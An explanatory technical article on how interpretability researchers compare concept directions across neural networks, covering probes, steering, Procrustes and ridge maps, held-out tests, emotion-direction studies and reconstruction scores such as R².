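# Alignment and reconstruction metrics for testing whether neural networks share a concept direction

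## Concept directions and why comparing them across models needs a map

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent, often find that a concept such as truth or fear corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. The further a list lies along the direction, the more of the concept the input contains. This raises the question of whether two separately trained networks share the direction. If they do, a detector of false statements built on one model could work on another, and researchers would also learn something about what training produces.

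The two networks don't use the same coordinates, though. The seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other, so the two directions can't be compared directly. Comparing them requires a map from one space into the other, and different ways of fitting and scoring that map can give different answers about the same pair of models.

### Activations, probes and steering

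An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token while it processes an input. A token is a word or piece of a word or, in image models, a patch of the picture. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, researchers usually use the residual stream as the activation. The residual stream is the sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of every block so far. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examines 17 language models with widths from 896 to 5120.

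A concept direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to represent a concept. The simplest way to compute one is the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used this method for sentiment. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and held back some of the reviews for testing. From the rest, they computed the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ is the mean activation over positive reviews and $\mu_0$ is the mean over negative ones.

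The other common method is a linear probe, a weight vector $w$ whose score $w^\top h$ on an activation $h$ should be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Most researchers train probes by logistic regression, but Sadeghi and Becker used the closed formula $w \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class and $\lambda$ sets how much that covariance counts. This formula gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, even if the class means differ there. The probe and the difference of means are therefore usually different vectors, even within one model.

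Probing means reading the score to detect the concept. Steering means adding the direction to the activations to change the output, for instance $h \leftarrow h + a\|h\|\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to unit length and $a$ is the strength. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed directions for six emotions in models that take both images and text. They added one of Qwen3-VL's own emotion directions at every image position while the model processed a photograph of a face. The log-probability of that emotion rose by 4.96 on average, and that of the other five fell by 1.43. Adding random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

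A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be mediocre for steering, and vice versa. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference of means. Yet for truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means at an equal side effect on unrelated text. So "the" direction for truth is an imprecise phrase even within one model. Acharya and colleagues add that some features need more than one dimension, so a single direction can only approximate them.

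### What a raw cosine leaves out

The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between models of different widths it does not exist, since a list of 896 numbers and a list of 5120 have no inner product. Between models of equal width it exists and means very little.

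Comparing concept directions across models requires a map because networks can represent the same information in different coordinates and still compute the same function. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we transform every activation by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection, with $Q^\top Q=I$) and replace $W$ with $WQ^\top$, the next layer still receives $(WQ^\top)(Qh)=Wh$. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) applied a full rotation to activations from layer 12 of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The rotation moved them by a summed squared difference of about 700,000, although a matching change in the later weights would leave the model's function unchanged.

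Real transformers have more parts than one matrix, but the argument mostly holds for them. Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues (2024) proved it in *SliceGPT* for networks that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales each activation to a standard length. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the two operations commute. Every block adds its output to the same running sum, so the same rotation has to be applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) explains. LayerNorm, another normalization step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to restore the symmetry by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

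A toy case shows what this does to concept directions. Two models have activations of two numbers each, and both process four statements.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| true, about cities | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| true, about numbers | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| false, about cities | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| false, about numbers | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so anything that can be computed from A's activations can also be computed from B's. If the next layer has weights (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, both models output 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Yet the difference of means for truth is (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B, and the cosine between them is 0. B's horizontal axis encodes topic, so adding A's truth direction to B's activations would push them towards "about numbers" without moving them along B's truth direction.

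Xing and colleagues found cosines near zero between the emotion directions of Ministral-3 and those of Qwen3-VL. By itself, this result is equally consistent with the models having nothing in common and with their having identical content in different coordinates.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that without normalization the later weights could absorb any invertible linear change of coordinates, including shears and stretches, whereas with RMSNorm they can absorb only a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, so the angle between two directions inside one normalized model is a property of that model. The angle between a direction in A and a direction in B isn't a property of either model, because each model's coordinates can be rotated independently. As Murphy and Brostow point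 out, normalization constrains each model on its own, so the argument doesn't guarantee that two separately trained models differ by a rotation.

### Fitting a map

A map between activation spaces is a function that takes a vector in A's space and returns one in B's. Nearly all the work here uses linear maps, which consist of a matrix $M$ and sometimes a constant offset. To fit one, researchers run the same inputs through both models, so that each input $i$ yields a pair of activations, $a_i$ in A and $b_i$ in B. For a language model and a vision model, the paired inputs can be a caption and its picture. Researchers fit the map on some of the pairs and test it on others, because a flexible map can match the pairs it was fitted on without generalizing to new ones.

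In the toy case, two pairs are enough. The linear map that sends the two true statements from their positions in A to their positions in B takes $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$. It also sends both false statements to their correct positions in B, and it maps $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$, which is B's native direction, the one computed from B's own activations.

Two objectives dominate. Orthogonal Procrustes permits only rotations and reflections:

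$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\ \sum_i \|R\,a_i-b_i\|^2 .$$

The solution comes from a singular value decomposition: write $\sum_i b_i a_i^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ and set $R=UV^\top$. When the widths differ, the same recipe gives a matrix that selects a subspace the models can match and rotates within it. Ridge regression permits any matrix but charges for large coefficients:

$$M=\arg\min_{M}\ \sum_i \|M a_i-b_i\|^2+\lambda\|M\|_F^2 ,$$

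where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the price. Researchers normally subtract the mean from each side first or fit an offset.

A Procrustes map preserves lengths and angles, so it can fit well only if the two sets of points already have nearly the same shape. Ridge regression can stretch some axes and flatten others, so it can fit well more easily, but a good fit is weaker evidence that the shapes match. Neither method is always better at carrying directions between models. In Murphy and Brostow's tests between language models, ridge carried directions for unseen words somewhat better than a rotation did. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that Procrustes kept much of the native effect of steering directions, while linear regression did less well.

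In either formula, $a_i$ and $b_i$ can be concept directions, one pair per concept, instead of activations. The vocabulary for these two cases is confusing. Xing and colleagues use "alignment" both for a Procrustes map fitted to five emotion directions, to see where it sends the sixth, and for one fitted to the two models' activations on ordinary photographs. Elsewhere the word refers to a similarity score that involves no map. Below, an *alignment map* is one fitted to carry chosen concept directions onto their counterparts, and a *reconstruction map* is one fitted to predict the other model's full activations on the same inputs, even where a source uses different terms. The usual score for an alignment map is the cosine between a mapped direction and the native one, preferably for a concept held out of the fit. The usual score for a reconstruction map is R², the share of the target activations'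 variance that the map predicts. Either kind of map can be fitted with Procrustes or ridge.

### Reuse and the convergence hypothesis

Much of the interest in mapping directions between models is practical, because every detector or steering direction takes labelled examples and careful tests to build, and new models keep arriving. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, computed steering directions in a small model and mapped them into a larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took directions from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that switch the response language and moved them to a 9-billion-parameter one. Depending on the language, the transferred directions tended either to perform nearly as well as native ones or to have almost no effect.

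The other motive is theoretical. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that pictures and text are partial projections of that reality. To compare two models, they mainly found each input's nearest neighbours in both and counted the overlap. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models.

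Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models are no more alike. Wider models score higher by chance when there are few inputs, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. They recomputed the scores relative to a baseline obtained by shuffling which input goes with which. Convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are near each other remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself cause this disappearance, so global convergence remains an open question.

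The work closest to concept directions is *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* by Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026). They compared displacements between concepts, such as dog minus cat, across 44 vision and language models, after aligning the models with a Procrustes map fitted on separate inputs. The mean cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between vision and language models. High cosines are a little easier to get here than with a rotation alone, because they first rescaled each model's activations to equal variance along every axis, which removes differences in stretch that a rotation cannot.

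### Four claims in one phrase

Part of this dispute is about what should count as agreement. Claims about single concepts are ambiguous in the same way, since "the models share the direction" can mean at least four things.

Saying that two models share a concept direction can mean merely that a probe trained separately on each model finds the concept. Probes find both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, which come from different families. This test uses no map between the models, and it could succeed even if their representations were arranged in quite unrelated ways.

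Sharing a concept direction can mean that two models' directions correspond under a map fitted without the concept. Xing and colleagues fitted a Procrustes map from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, without using emotion directions or labels. The mean cosine between mapped and native emotion directions rose from near zero to 0.47. It reached 0.70 when they used photographs of neutral faces instead of ImageNet, so the cosine depends on the fitting data as well as on the two models.

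Sharing a concept direction can also mean that the concept has the same relations to other concepts in both models. For example, fear might be closer to surprise than to happiness in both. Testing this also requires no map, because rotations don't change angles. Xing and colleagues correlated the pairwise dissimilarities among the six emotions across architectures and found a median correlation of 0.95 when the stimuli were the same, though six emotions give only fifteen pairs.

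The last claim is that adding the mapped direction to B's activations changes B's behaviour in the same way as adding B's own direction. Without a map, Ministral-3's emotion directions had essentially no selective effect in Qwen3-VL. They raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33 after the ImageNet map and by 4.11 after the neutral-face map, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own directions.

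One of these claims can hold while another fails. The relations among emotion directions matched closely across architectures, but for the same two models, a rotation fitted on five of the directions placed the sixth at an average cosine of only 0.31 with its native counterpart. Within a single model, Xing and colleagues found that directions computed from stories and from images had cosines of just 0.15–0.31 but steered the model's reading of faces in much the same way. Han damaged a language model and then restored its activations until they stood in almost the same relations to one another as the original's, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse.

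Reading and steering can also transfer between models to different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and differences of means between their models with ridge maps fitted on neutral text, using a different rule for each. The probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. The differences of means kept 44–93% of the native steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The 12 comparisons are far from independent because they all involve the same three models, and nine are inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

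## Maps fitted to the concept directions themselves

An alignment map can reach a cosine of 1, or very nearly 1, on the concepts it was fitted to, even if the two models have nothing in common. Whether this happens depends on the number of concepts and how much freedom the map has.

### One pair always fits

Suppose that a concept has the unit vector $u$ in A and the unit vector $v$ in B, and that the models have the same width. If $u$ and $v$ happen to be equal, the map can leave everything where it is. Otherwise, define

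$$H=I-2ww^\top,\qquad w=\frac{u-v}{\|u-v\|}.$$

This is a reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies along $w$ and leaves the perpendicular part alone, so it preserves all lengths and angles. Both vectors have length 1, so $\|u-v\|^2=2-2u^\top v$, while $(u-v)^\top u=1-u^\top v$, which is half as much. Therefore

$$Hu=u-\frac{2(u-v)^\top u}{\|u-v\|^2}\,(u-v)=u-(u-v)=v.$$

Nothing in this argument depends on what $u$ and $v$ stand for. Let A's direction for fear be $(1,0)$ and B's direction for tax law be $(0.6,0.8)$. Then

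$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and $H$ carries fear exactly onto tax law. A rotation in the plane that contains both vectors would do the same job, and when the models have different widths, padding the shorter vector with zeros is enough to make the construction work.

A fitted cosine of 1 on one concept is no evidence that two models share it, because the result would be the same for any two models and any two concepts, even if one direction were random noise.

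### Several pairs at once

With more than one concept, it matters whether the map can stretch the space. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are A's concept directions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and let $Y$ hold B's directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ in the same order. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then $X^\top X$ has an inverse, and the linear map

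$$M=Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

satisfies $MX=Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X=Y$. Every direction lands exactly on its partner. The proof puts no condition on $Y$, so it would go through just as well if someone scrambled B's labels and paired fear with joy. Independence is also a mild requirement, because a few hundred directions in a space of several thousand dimensions will usually satisfy it. The penalty in ridge regression keeps the fit from being quite exact, but the fit approaches exactness as the penalty shrinks.

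A rotation has less freedom because it can't change the angle between two vectors. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ with $Qa_i=b_i$ for every $i$ exists exactly when

$$a_i^\top a_j=b_i^\top b_j\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

It is easy to see that the condition is necessary: if $Q$ exists, then $b_i^\top b_j=a_i^\top Q^\top Q\,a_j=a_i^\top a_j$. To see that it is sufficient, define $Q$ on weighted sums of A's directions by sending $\sum_i c_i a_i$ to $\sum_i c_i b_i$. The squared length of the result is

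$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i b_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,b_i^\top b_j=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,a_i^\top a_j=\Big\|\sum_i c_i a_i\Big\|^2,$$

so $Q$ preserves lengths. The same equation shows that the definition is consistent. If two sets of weights give the same vector in A, their difference has length zero in A, hence also in B. That leaves the vectors perpendicular to all of A's concept directions. They form a space of the same dimension as the corresponding one in B, and any rotation from one to the other completes $Q$.

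For unit vectors these inner products are cosines, so a perfect Procrustes fit to unit-length concept directions means that the concepts have the same cosines with one another in both models. That would be a real finding about the models, but fits are not perfect in practice.

A good but imperfect fit means much less than a perfect one. Suppose the directions for fear and surprise have a cosine of 0.5 in A (an angle of 60 degrees) and −0.5 in B (120 degrees), so they are partly aligned in A and partly opposed in B. The best rotation lines up the midpoints of the two pairs and leaves each direction 30 degrees from its partner, which gives a fitted cosine of 0.87. Someone who saw only the 0.87 would probably conclude that the two emotions are related in the same way in both models.

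### Six random directions in 4,096 dimensions

Unrelated directions can fit even better than that, because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. All three main models in the emotion study by Xing and colleagues have a width of 4,096, which gives a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

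If we draw six random directions for A and, independently, another six for B, the fifteen pairwise cosines in each set will be around 0.016 in size, so the directions within each set are nearly perpendicular. For that reason alone, the two tables of cosines nearly match and the condition for an exact rotation nearly holds.

It is possible to work out how good the fit will be. When the mutual cosines are small, the total squared distance that remains after the best rotation is about a quarter of the summed squared differences between the two tables. Each table has 30 off-diagonal entries, counting every pair twice, and the squared difference between an entry in one and the same entry in the other averages 2/4,096. The total squared distance is then about

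$$\tfrac14\times30\times\tfrac{2}{4096}\approx0.0037,$$

or 0.0006 per direction. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the average fitted cosine is about 0.9997. A rotation thus carries six random directions to within a degree and a half of six others that have no relation to them.

The same approximation gives a fitted cosine of $1-(k-1)/(4d)$ for $k$ random directions when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Even 171 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a fitted cosine of about 0.99. Xing and colleagues therefore call the cosine from a fit on all six emotions "only an optimistic description of alignability".

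### Comparing the mutual cosines without a map

The quality of a Procrustes fit to unit-length directions depends only on each network's table of cosines between its concept directions, so researchers can also compare the two tables directly, without fitting a map. This comparison is a better test for small sets of concepts. The random directions that a rotation aligned at 0.9997 have tables with no systematic correlation, because the small cosines in one table are unrelated to those in the other.

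*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) builds a family of methods on angles, which don't depend on a model's coordinates. The basic method describes each activation by its angles to a fixed set of shared examples, which gives two models common coordinates without a fitted map.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) applied a table comparison to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong computed each model's directions for twenty emotions and a neutral category from short prose passages, subtracted their common mean, and measured the cosine distance between each pair of directions. The rank correlations of these distances between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 among five of the six model families. A Qwen model and a Llama model at opposite ends of a behavioural measure of compliance still had a correlation of 0.81, so similar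 relations among emotion directions don't imply similar behaviour.

The base version of the remaining model, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Jeong doesn't conclude from this that it represents emotions differently, because its activations nearly all point the same way, which Jeong thinks makes cosine comparisons unreliable.

Tables of cosines also depend on how researchers compute the directions. Jeong compares directions computed while a model reads about an emotion with directions computed while it writes about one. The correlation between the two was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two models that have the same relations among concepts under one extraction method might therefore not have them under another.

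### Predicting a concept left out of the fit

Researchers who want a map can avoid the trivial fits by holding out one concept. They fit the map on the other concepts, apply it to A's direction for the held-out concept, and check whether the result is close to B's. With the six random directions, a rotation fitted on five would match those five almost perfectly, but its prediction for the sixth would have a cosine of around 0.016, positive or negative, with B's actual direction, which is no better than chance.

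The test comes from work on word embeddings, which represent each word of a language as a single vector. To align two languages, researchers fit a map on some entries of a bilingual dictionary and check whether it places other words nearest to their translations. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, uses the same procedure for emotions, calls it the standard test in cross-lingual alignment, and cites a 2017 paper on bilingual word vectors by Smith and colleagues.

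What a good prediction shows follows from splitting the held-out direction into two parts. Let $a$ be the held-out unit vector in A, and write

$$a=\sum_i c_i a_i+r,$$

where the sum is the part that the fitted directions can express and $r$ is perpendicular to all of them. A rotation that fits the other concepts exactly sends $a$ to $\sum_i c_i b_i+Qr$. The fit determines the sum completely. If fear in A is partly surprise minus a bit of happiness, the map predicts the same recipe in B. The fit says nothing about $Qr$, except that it has the same length as $r$ and is perpendicular to the $b_i$.

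If a map fitted to other concepts sends a held-out concept's direction close to its counterpart in the second model, that is evidence that the concept has similar relations to the other concepts in both models. A cosine measured on the concepts used to fit the map can't show this. The evidence is still about the concepts as a group, so a held-out test can't confirm the direction for a single concept, such as fear, in isolation.

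The two parts also determine how high the score can go. Let $s=\|\sum_i c_i a_i\|^2$ be the share of the held-out vector's squared length that the fitted directions express. If the relations among the concepts are identical in the two models, then

$$\cos(Qa,b)=s+(Qr)^\top r',$$

where $b$ is the native direction in B and $r'$ is its own perpendicular part. The last term could be anything from $-(1-s)$ to $1-s$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a map chosen without knowledge of the held-out concept will usually make it close to zero, so the expected score is about $s$ and not 1.

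Suppose six concept directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5 in both models. The projection of the sixth onto the span of the other five then has a fraction $s = 5/12$ of its squared length, so a rotation fitted on the five will score about 0.42 on the sixth, even though these cosines are the same in both models. The unrestricted map $M$ scores 0.65 on the same data because it sends the part of the sixth perpendicular to that span to zero, which raises the cosine to $\sqrt s$.

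In the extreme case, the held-out concept is perpendicular to all the fitted ones. Suppose the fit uses six emotions and the held-out concept is truth, which is perpendicular to all six in both models. A rotation can then match the emotions perfectly and send A's truth direction to any direction perpendicular to B's emotions, including B's truth direction and its exact opposite. The map $M$ sends A's truth direction to zero, which has no direction. In both cases, the score can't be used to tell whether B has a truth direction or whether it resembles A's.

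Among the rotations that fit five emotion directions equally well, Xing and colleagues choose the one closest to leaving every vector unchanged. This convention makes the result reproducible, but whatever the fit doesn't determine keeps roughly the coordinates it had in A, and there is no reason to expect those coordinates to be right in B. A low held-out score can mean that two models arrange their concepts differently, or only that the fitted concepts contained too little information about the held-out one.

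### Vectors that sum to zero

Leaving a concept out can also fail in the opposite way and give unrelated models a high score. The cause is a routine step in computing the directions. To isolate what is specific to each emotion, researchers often subtract the mean over all the emotions from the activation mean for each one. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so

$$a_6=-(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5),$$

and the same equation holds in B. Any linear map that sends the first five directions of A to those of B must then send the sixth to its partner as well:

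$$Ma_6=-(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4+b_5)=b_6.$$

The held-out cosine is 1, and the models played no part in it.

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't stop it from fitting unrelated directions. Suppose we subtract the mean from each of the two unrelated sets of six random directions used earlier. In both sets, every pair of directions then has a cosine close to −1/5, the value for six equally spaced vectors that sum to zero. A rotation can match any five directions almost perfectly across the two sets, and the sixth follows because each set sums to zero. Scaling the vectors to unit length afterwards changes the weights in the sum, but the sixth still lies in the span of the others.

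A label-shuffling test can detect this. Xing and colleagues scramble which vector belongs to which emotion in one set, then rerun the entire procedure, including a new fit for each held-out emotion. They do this for 500 shuffles and measure how many standard deviations the real score lies above the shuffled ones. The scrambled vectors still sum to zero, which inflates the shuffled scores as much as the real one. With the random directions, the real pairing and every shuffle would score close to 1, so the real pairing would have no advantage. If the real score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones, fear's relations to the other emotions in A must resemble fear's relations in B more than they resemble those of disgust or joy in B.

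Xing and colleagues also subtract the mean of the five training vectors in each model before fitting, which directly removes much of the boost. The fit then uses only differences among the five. When the six vectors are equally spaced, the sixth is perpendicular to all these differences, so the training vectors no longer help predict it. The map can predict the sixth vector only to the extent that it is closer to some of the five than to others.

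Neither step makes the held-out emotion truly new. Its activations contributed to the mean that was subtracted from the other five, and its vector describes how it differs from the group average. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a test of how the six vectors relate to each other, which is different from finding an emotion without any examples of it.

### 171 emotions in six Gemma models

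Six concepts leave most of a space undetermined, so having more helps. Hollowell used 171 emotions in six versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of language models. The versions were the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter sizes, each before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hollowell had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, and gave every model the same stories.

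For each story, Hollowell averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onward, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The direction for an emotion was the mean over its 1,200 stories minus the mean over all stories. Hollowell then removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, to filter out general properties of text.

The models have widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608. An unrestricted linear map would have had more than enough freedom to fit all the training emotions in any pairing, so Hollowell restricted the map to a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, and a single change of scale for all emotions. This map preserves every angle unless the target model is narrower than the source.

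Hollowell split the emotions at random into five groups, fitted the map on four of them (136 or 137 emotions) and predicted the fifth, repeating this until every emotion had been predicted once by a map that hadn't used it. Hollowell scored each prediction by sorting all 171 native vectors in the target model by their closeness to it and noting the rank of the correct one. Guessing would rank the correct emotion first once in 171 attempts on average.

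The main comparison, chosen in advance, mapped vectors from the smallest base model to the largest. The correct emotion ranked first in all 171 cases, and the median cosine between the mapped and native vectors was 0.972. Hollowell then scrambled the pairing of emotions between the models 10,000 times, refitting the map each time, and no scrambled version matched the real one. Across all thirty ordered pairs of the six models, the correct emotion ranked first in all but two of 5,130 predictions.

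Hollowell's vectors sum to zero, but this can't explain the result. Each fit leaves out 34 or 35 emotions at once, so the constraint determines only the sum of the omitted vectors, not each vector individually. Hollowell also repeated the test with a mean computed from the training emotions alone, and the median cosine changed by 0.001.

The perpendicular part isn't much of a problem here either. The variance of the 171 vectors is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over only seven or eight directions, so 137 emotions cover nearly everything the other 34 could contain. The median of 0.972 isn't directly comparable to the average of 0.31 that Xing and colleagues found with six emotions in two different architectures, partly because the smaller set would have scored lower even with the same degree of agreement.

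The match also goes beyond a few broad properties. After Hollowell removed each model's two leading directions, which roughly track how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, 96.5% of the emotions still came first. Keeping only the ten leading components of the source vectors gave 74%, and keeping forty gave 99%. Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten families of similar ones and held out one family at a time. Every emotion still came first, so the map doesn't depend on having a near-synonym in the training set.

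Much of this follows from the mutual cosines. Hollowell compared the 171-by-171 tables of these cosines directly for nine of the model pairs and found agreements of 0.992 to 0.996, measured as the cosine between the two tables' entries. Resampling the stories within one model usually gave an agreement of at least 0.998. When two tables are this similar, a rotation can map one model's vectors onto the other's with little error. The six models arrange their emotion vectors in nearly the same way, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

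### The bag-of-words baseline

It is harder to tell whether the models share emotion concepts, because they all processed the same stories. Stories about fear use different words from stories about pride, but presumably share some words with stories about panic. The 171 emotions are therefore already related to one another through the words in their stories. Two models that did little more than record which words occurred could reproduce those relations and pass the test.

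Hollowell's results give two reasons to take this possibility seriously. One comes from the embedding table, which holds the fixed vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Hollowell built emotion vectors by averaging these token vectors over the stories, cleaned them as before and refitted the maps. Retrieval was perfect, with every held-out emotion ranked first in all thirty ordered pairs, and median cosines were between 0.94 and 0.96. The averages depend only on how often each token occurs, and none of the models' layers were used to compute them.

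The other is a baseline that uses no neural network. A bag of words represents a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order. This baseline would be pointless on the original test, because both models were given the same stories, so the word counts would be identical and every emotion would match itself. Hollowell therefore ran it on a harder version, with source vectors from stories on 50 of the topics and target vectors from stories on the other 50.

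| Vectors compared across different story topics | Correct emotion came first |
|---|---|
| Two different models, with a fitted rotation | 87.1–91.8% |
| One model compared with itself | 87.7–92.4% |
| Bag of words, with no fitted map | 87.7% and 88.3% |

The bag of words has two figures, one for each direction between the halves, and neither changed when Hollowell removed single-word names of emotions from the stories. Some pairs of models did slightly worse than the bag of words, and the best pair did about four percentage points better. Hollowell concludes that lexical information alone is enough for strong performance on this task, which limits what the result can show.

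The agreement between the models holds despite the baseline. Comparing two models across topics gave about the same accuracy as comparing a model with itself across topics, so changing the model reduced accuracy very little. The baseline does weaken the case that this agreement reflects a shared concept, such as guilt. Two models that both represent guilt would pass the test, but so would two that both preserve the word statistics of stories about guilt, with about the same score.

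The 10,000 shuffles don't distinguish between these explanations, because scrambling the emotion labels breaks the correspondence between concepts and the correspondence between vocabularies at the same time. The shuffles rule out an accidental match, but a match produced by the bag of words wouldn't be accidental either.

The models' vectors at two-thirds depth track human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are better than the embedding-table vectors do, with correlations of 0.71–0.78 against 0.48–0.51. The layers therefore add something, and we can't conclude that the models only count words. The retrieval test is too easy to show this, because word frequencies alone get most of the way to a perfect score.

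The choice of models also makes agreement likely. All six come from one family and share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and much of their training background. Hollowell proposes repeating the test in a second family and between the two families, with at least one pair of models in each also given stories from a different generator. If the directions then stopped matching, researchers could tell whether the family or the stories were responsible. Directions computed from photographs, like some in the study by Xing and colleagues, avoid the problem of shared vocabulary, but two models given the same photographs could still agree because of visual features that have little to do with emotion.

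## Maps fitted to reconstruct full activations

Researchers fit a reconstruction map on ordinary text without using any concept directions, so every concept is held out and the map avoids the trivial fits of an alignment map. But the usual scores average over all the variation in B's activations, and a single concept may account for very little of it.

### From shared texts to a score

Once both models have processed the same texts, researchers decide which activations to pair. This takes care because two models often split a text into different tokens. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) paired each token in one model with the token in the other that ends at the same character or, if there was none, with the next token to end after it. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used only the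 final token of each prompt, the only position where a language model has access to the whole prompt. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text.

When researchers set data aside for testing, it is safer to split by text than by token, because tokens from the same text have related activations. On the remaining texts, they compute the mean activations $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and subtract them. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ now stand for the centred activations, setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives

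$$M=S_{BA}(S_{AA}+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad S_{BA}=\sum_i b_i a_i^\top,\quad S_{AA}=\sum_i a_i a_i^\top .$$

For a new activation $a$, the prediction is $\hat b=\bar b+M(a-\bar a)$. A map from B to A must be fitted separately. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, it isn't the inverse of the first map, which has no inverse when the widths differ. The two maps can have very different scores. If B's activations contain only part of the information in A's, A may predict B perfectly while B predicts A badly.

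The simplest score is the mean squared error over the $n$ test activations and the $d$ coordinates of B:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_i\|b_i-\hat b_i\|^2 ,$$

where $b_i$ is once more the uncentred activation. Its size depends on the scale of B's activations, so errors for different target models aren't comparable. R² fixes this by dividing by the total variation:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|b_i-\hat b_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|b_i-\bar b\|^2}.$$

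The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a map that always predicts the mean, and it can be negative on unseen texts. It means little on the texts used to fit the map, because an unpenalized map can usually reach 1 on them if A has more coordinates than there are paired activations. An unrestricted map can fit any few hundred concept directions for the same reason.

### Total R² is a variance-weighted average

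Let $q_1,\dots,q_d$ be the principal axes of B's test activations. These are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered so that the first lies along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Write $e_i=b_i-\hat b_i$ for the error. Because the axes are perpendicular, $\|e_i\|^2=\sum_j(q_j^\top e_i)^2$, and the total variation splits up in the same way. Each axis therefore has its own R²:

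$$R^2_j=1-\frac{\sum_i(q_j^\top e_i)^2}{V_j},\qquad V_j=\sum_i\big(q_j^\top(b_i-\bar b)\big)^2 .$$

Substituting these into the definition of total R² gives

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_j V_j\,R^2_j}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

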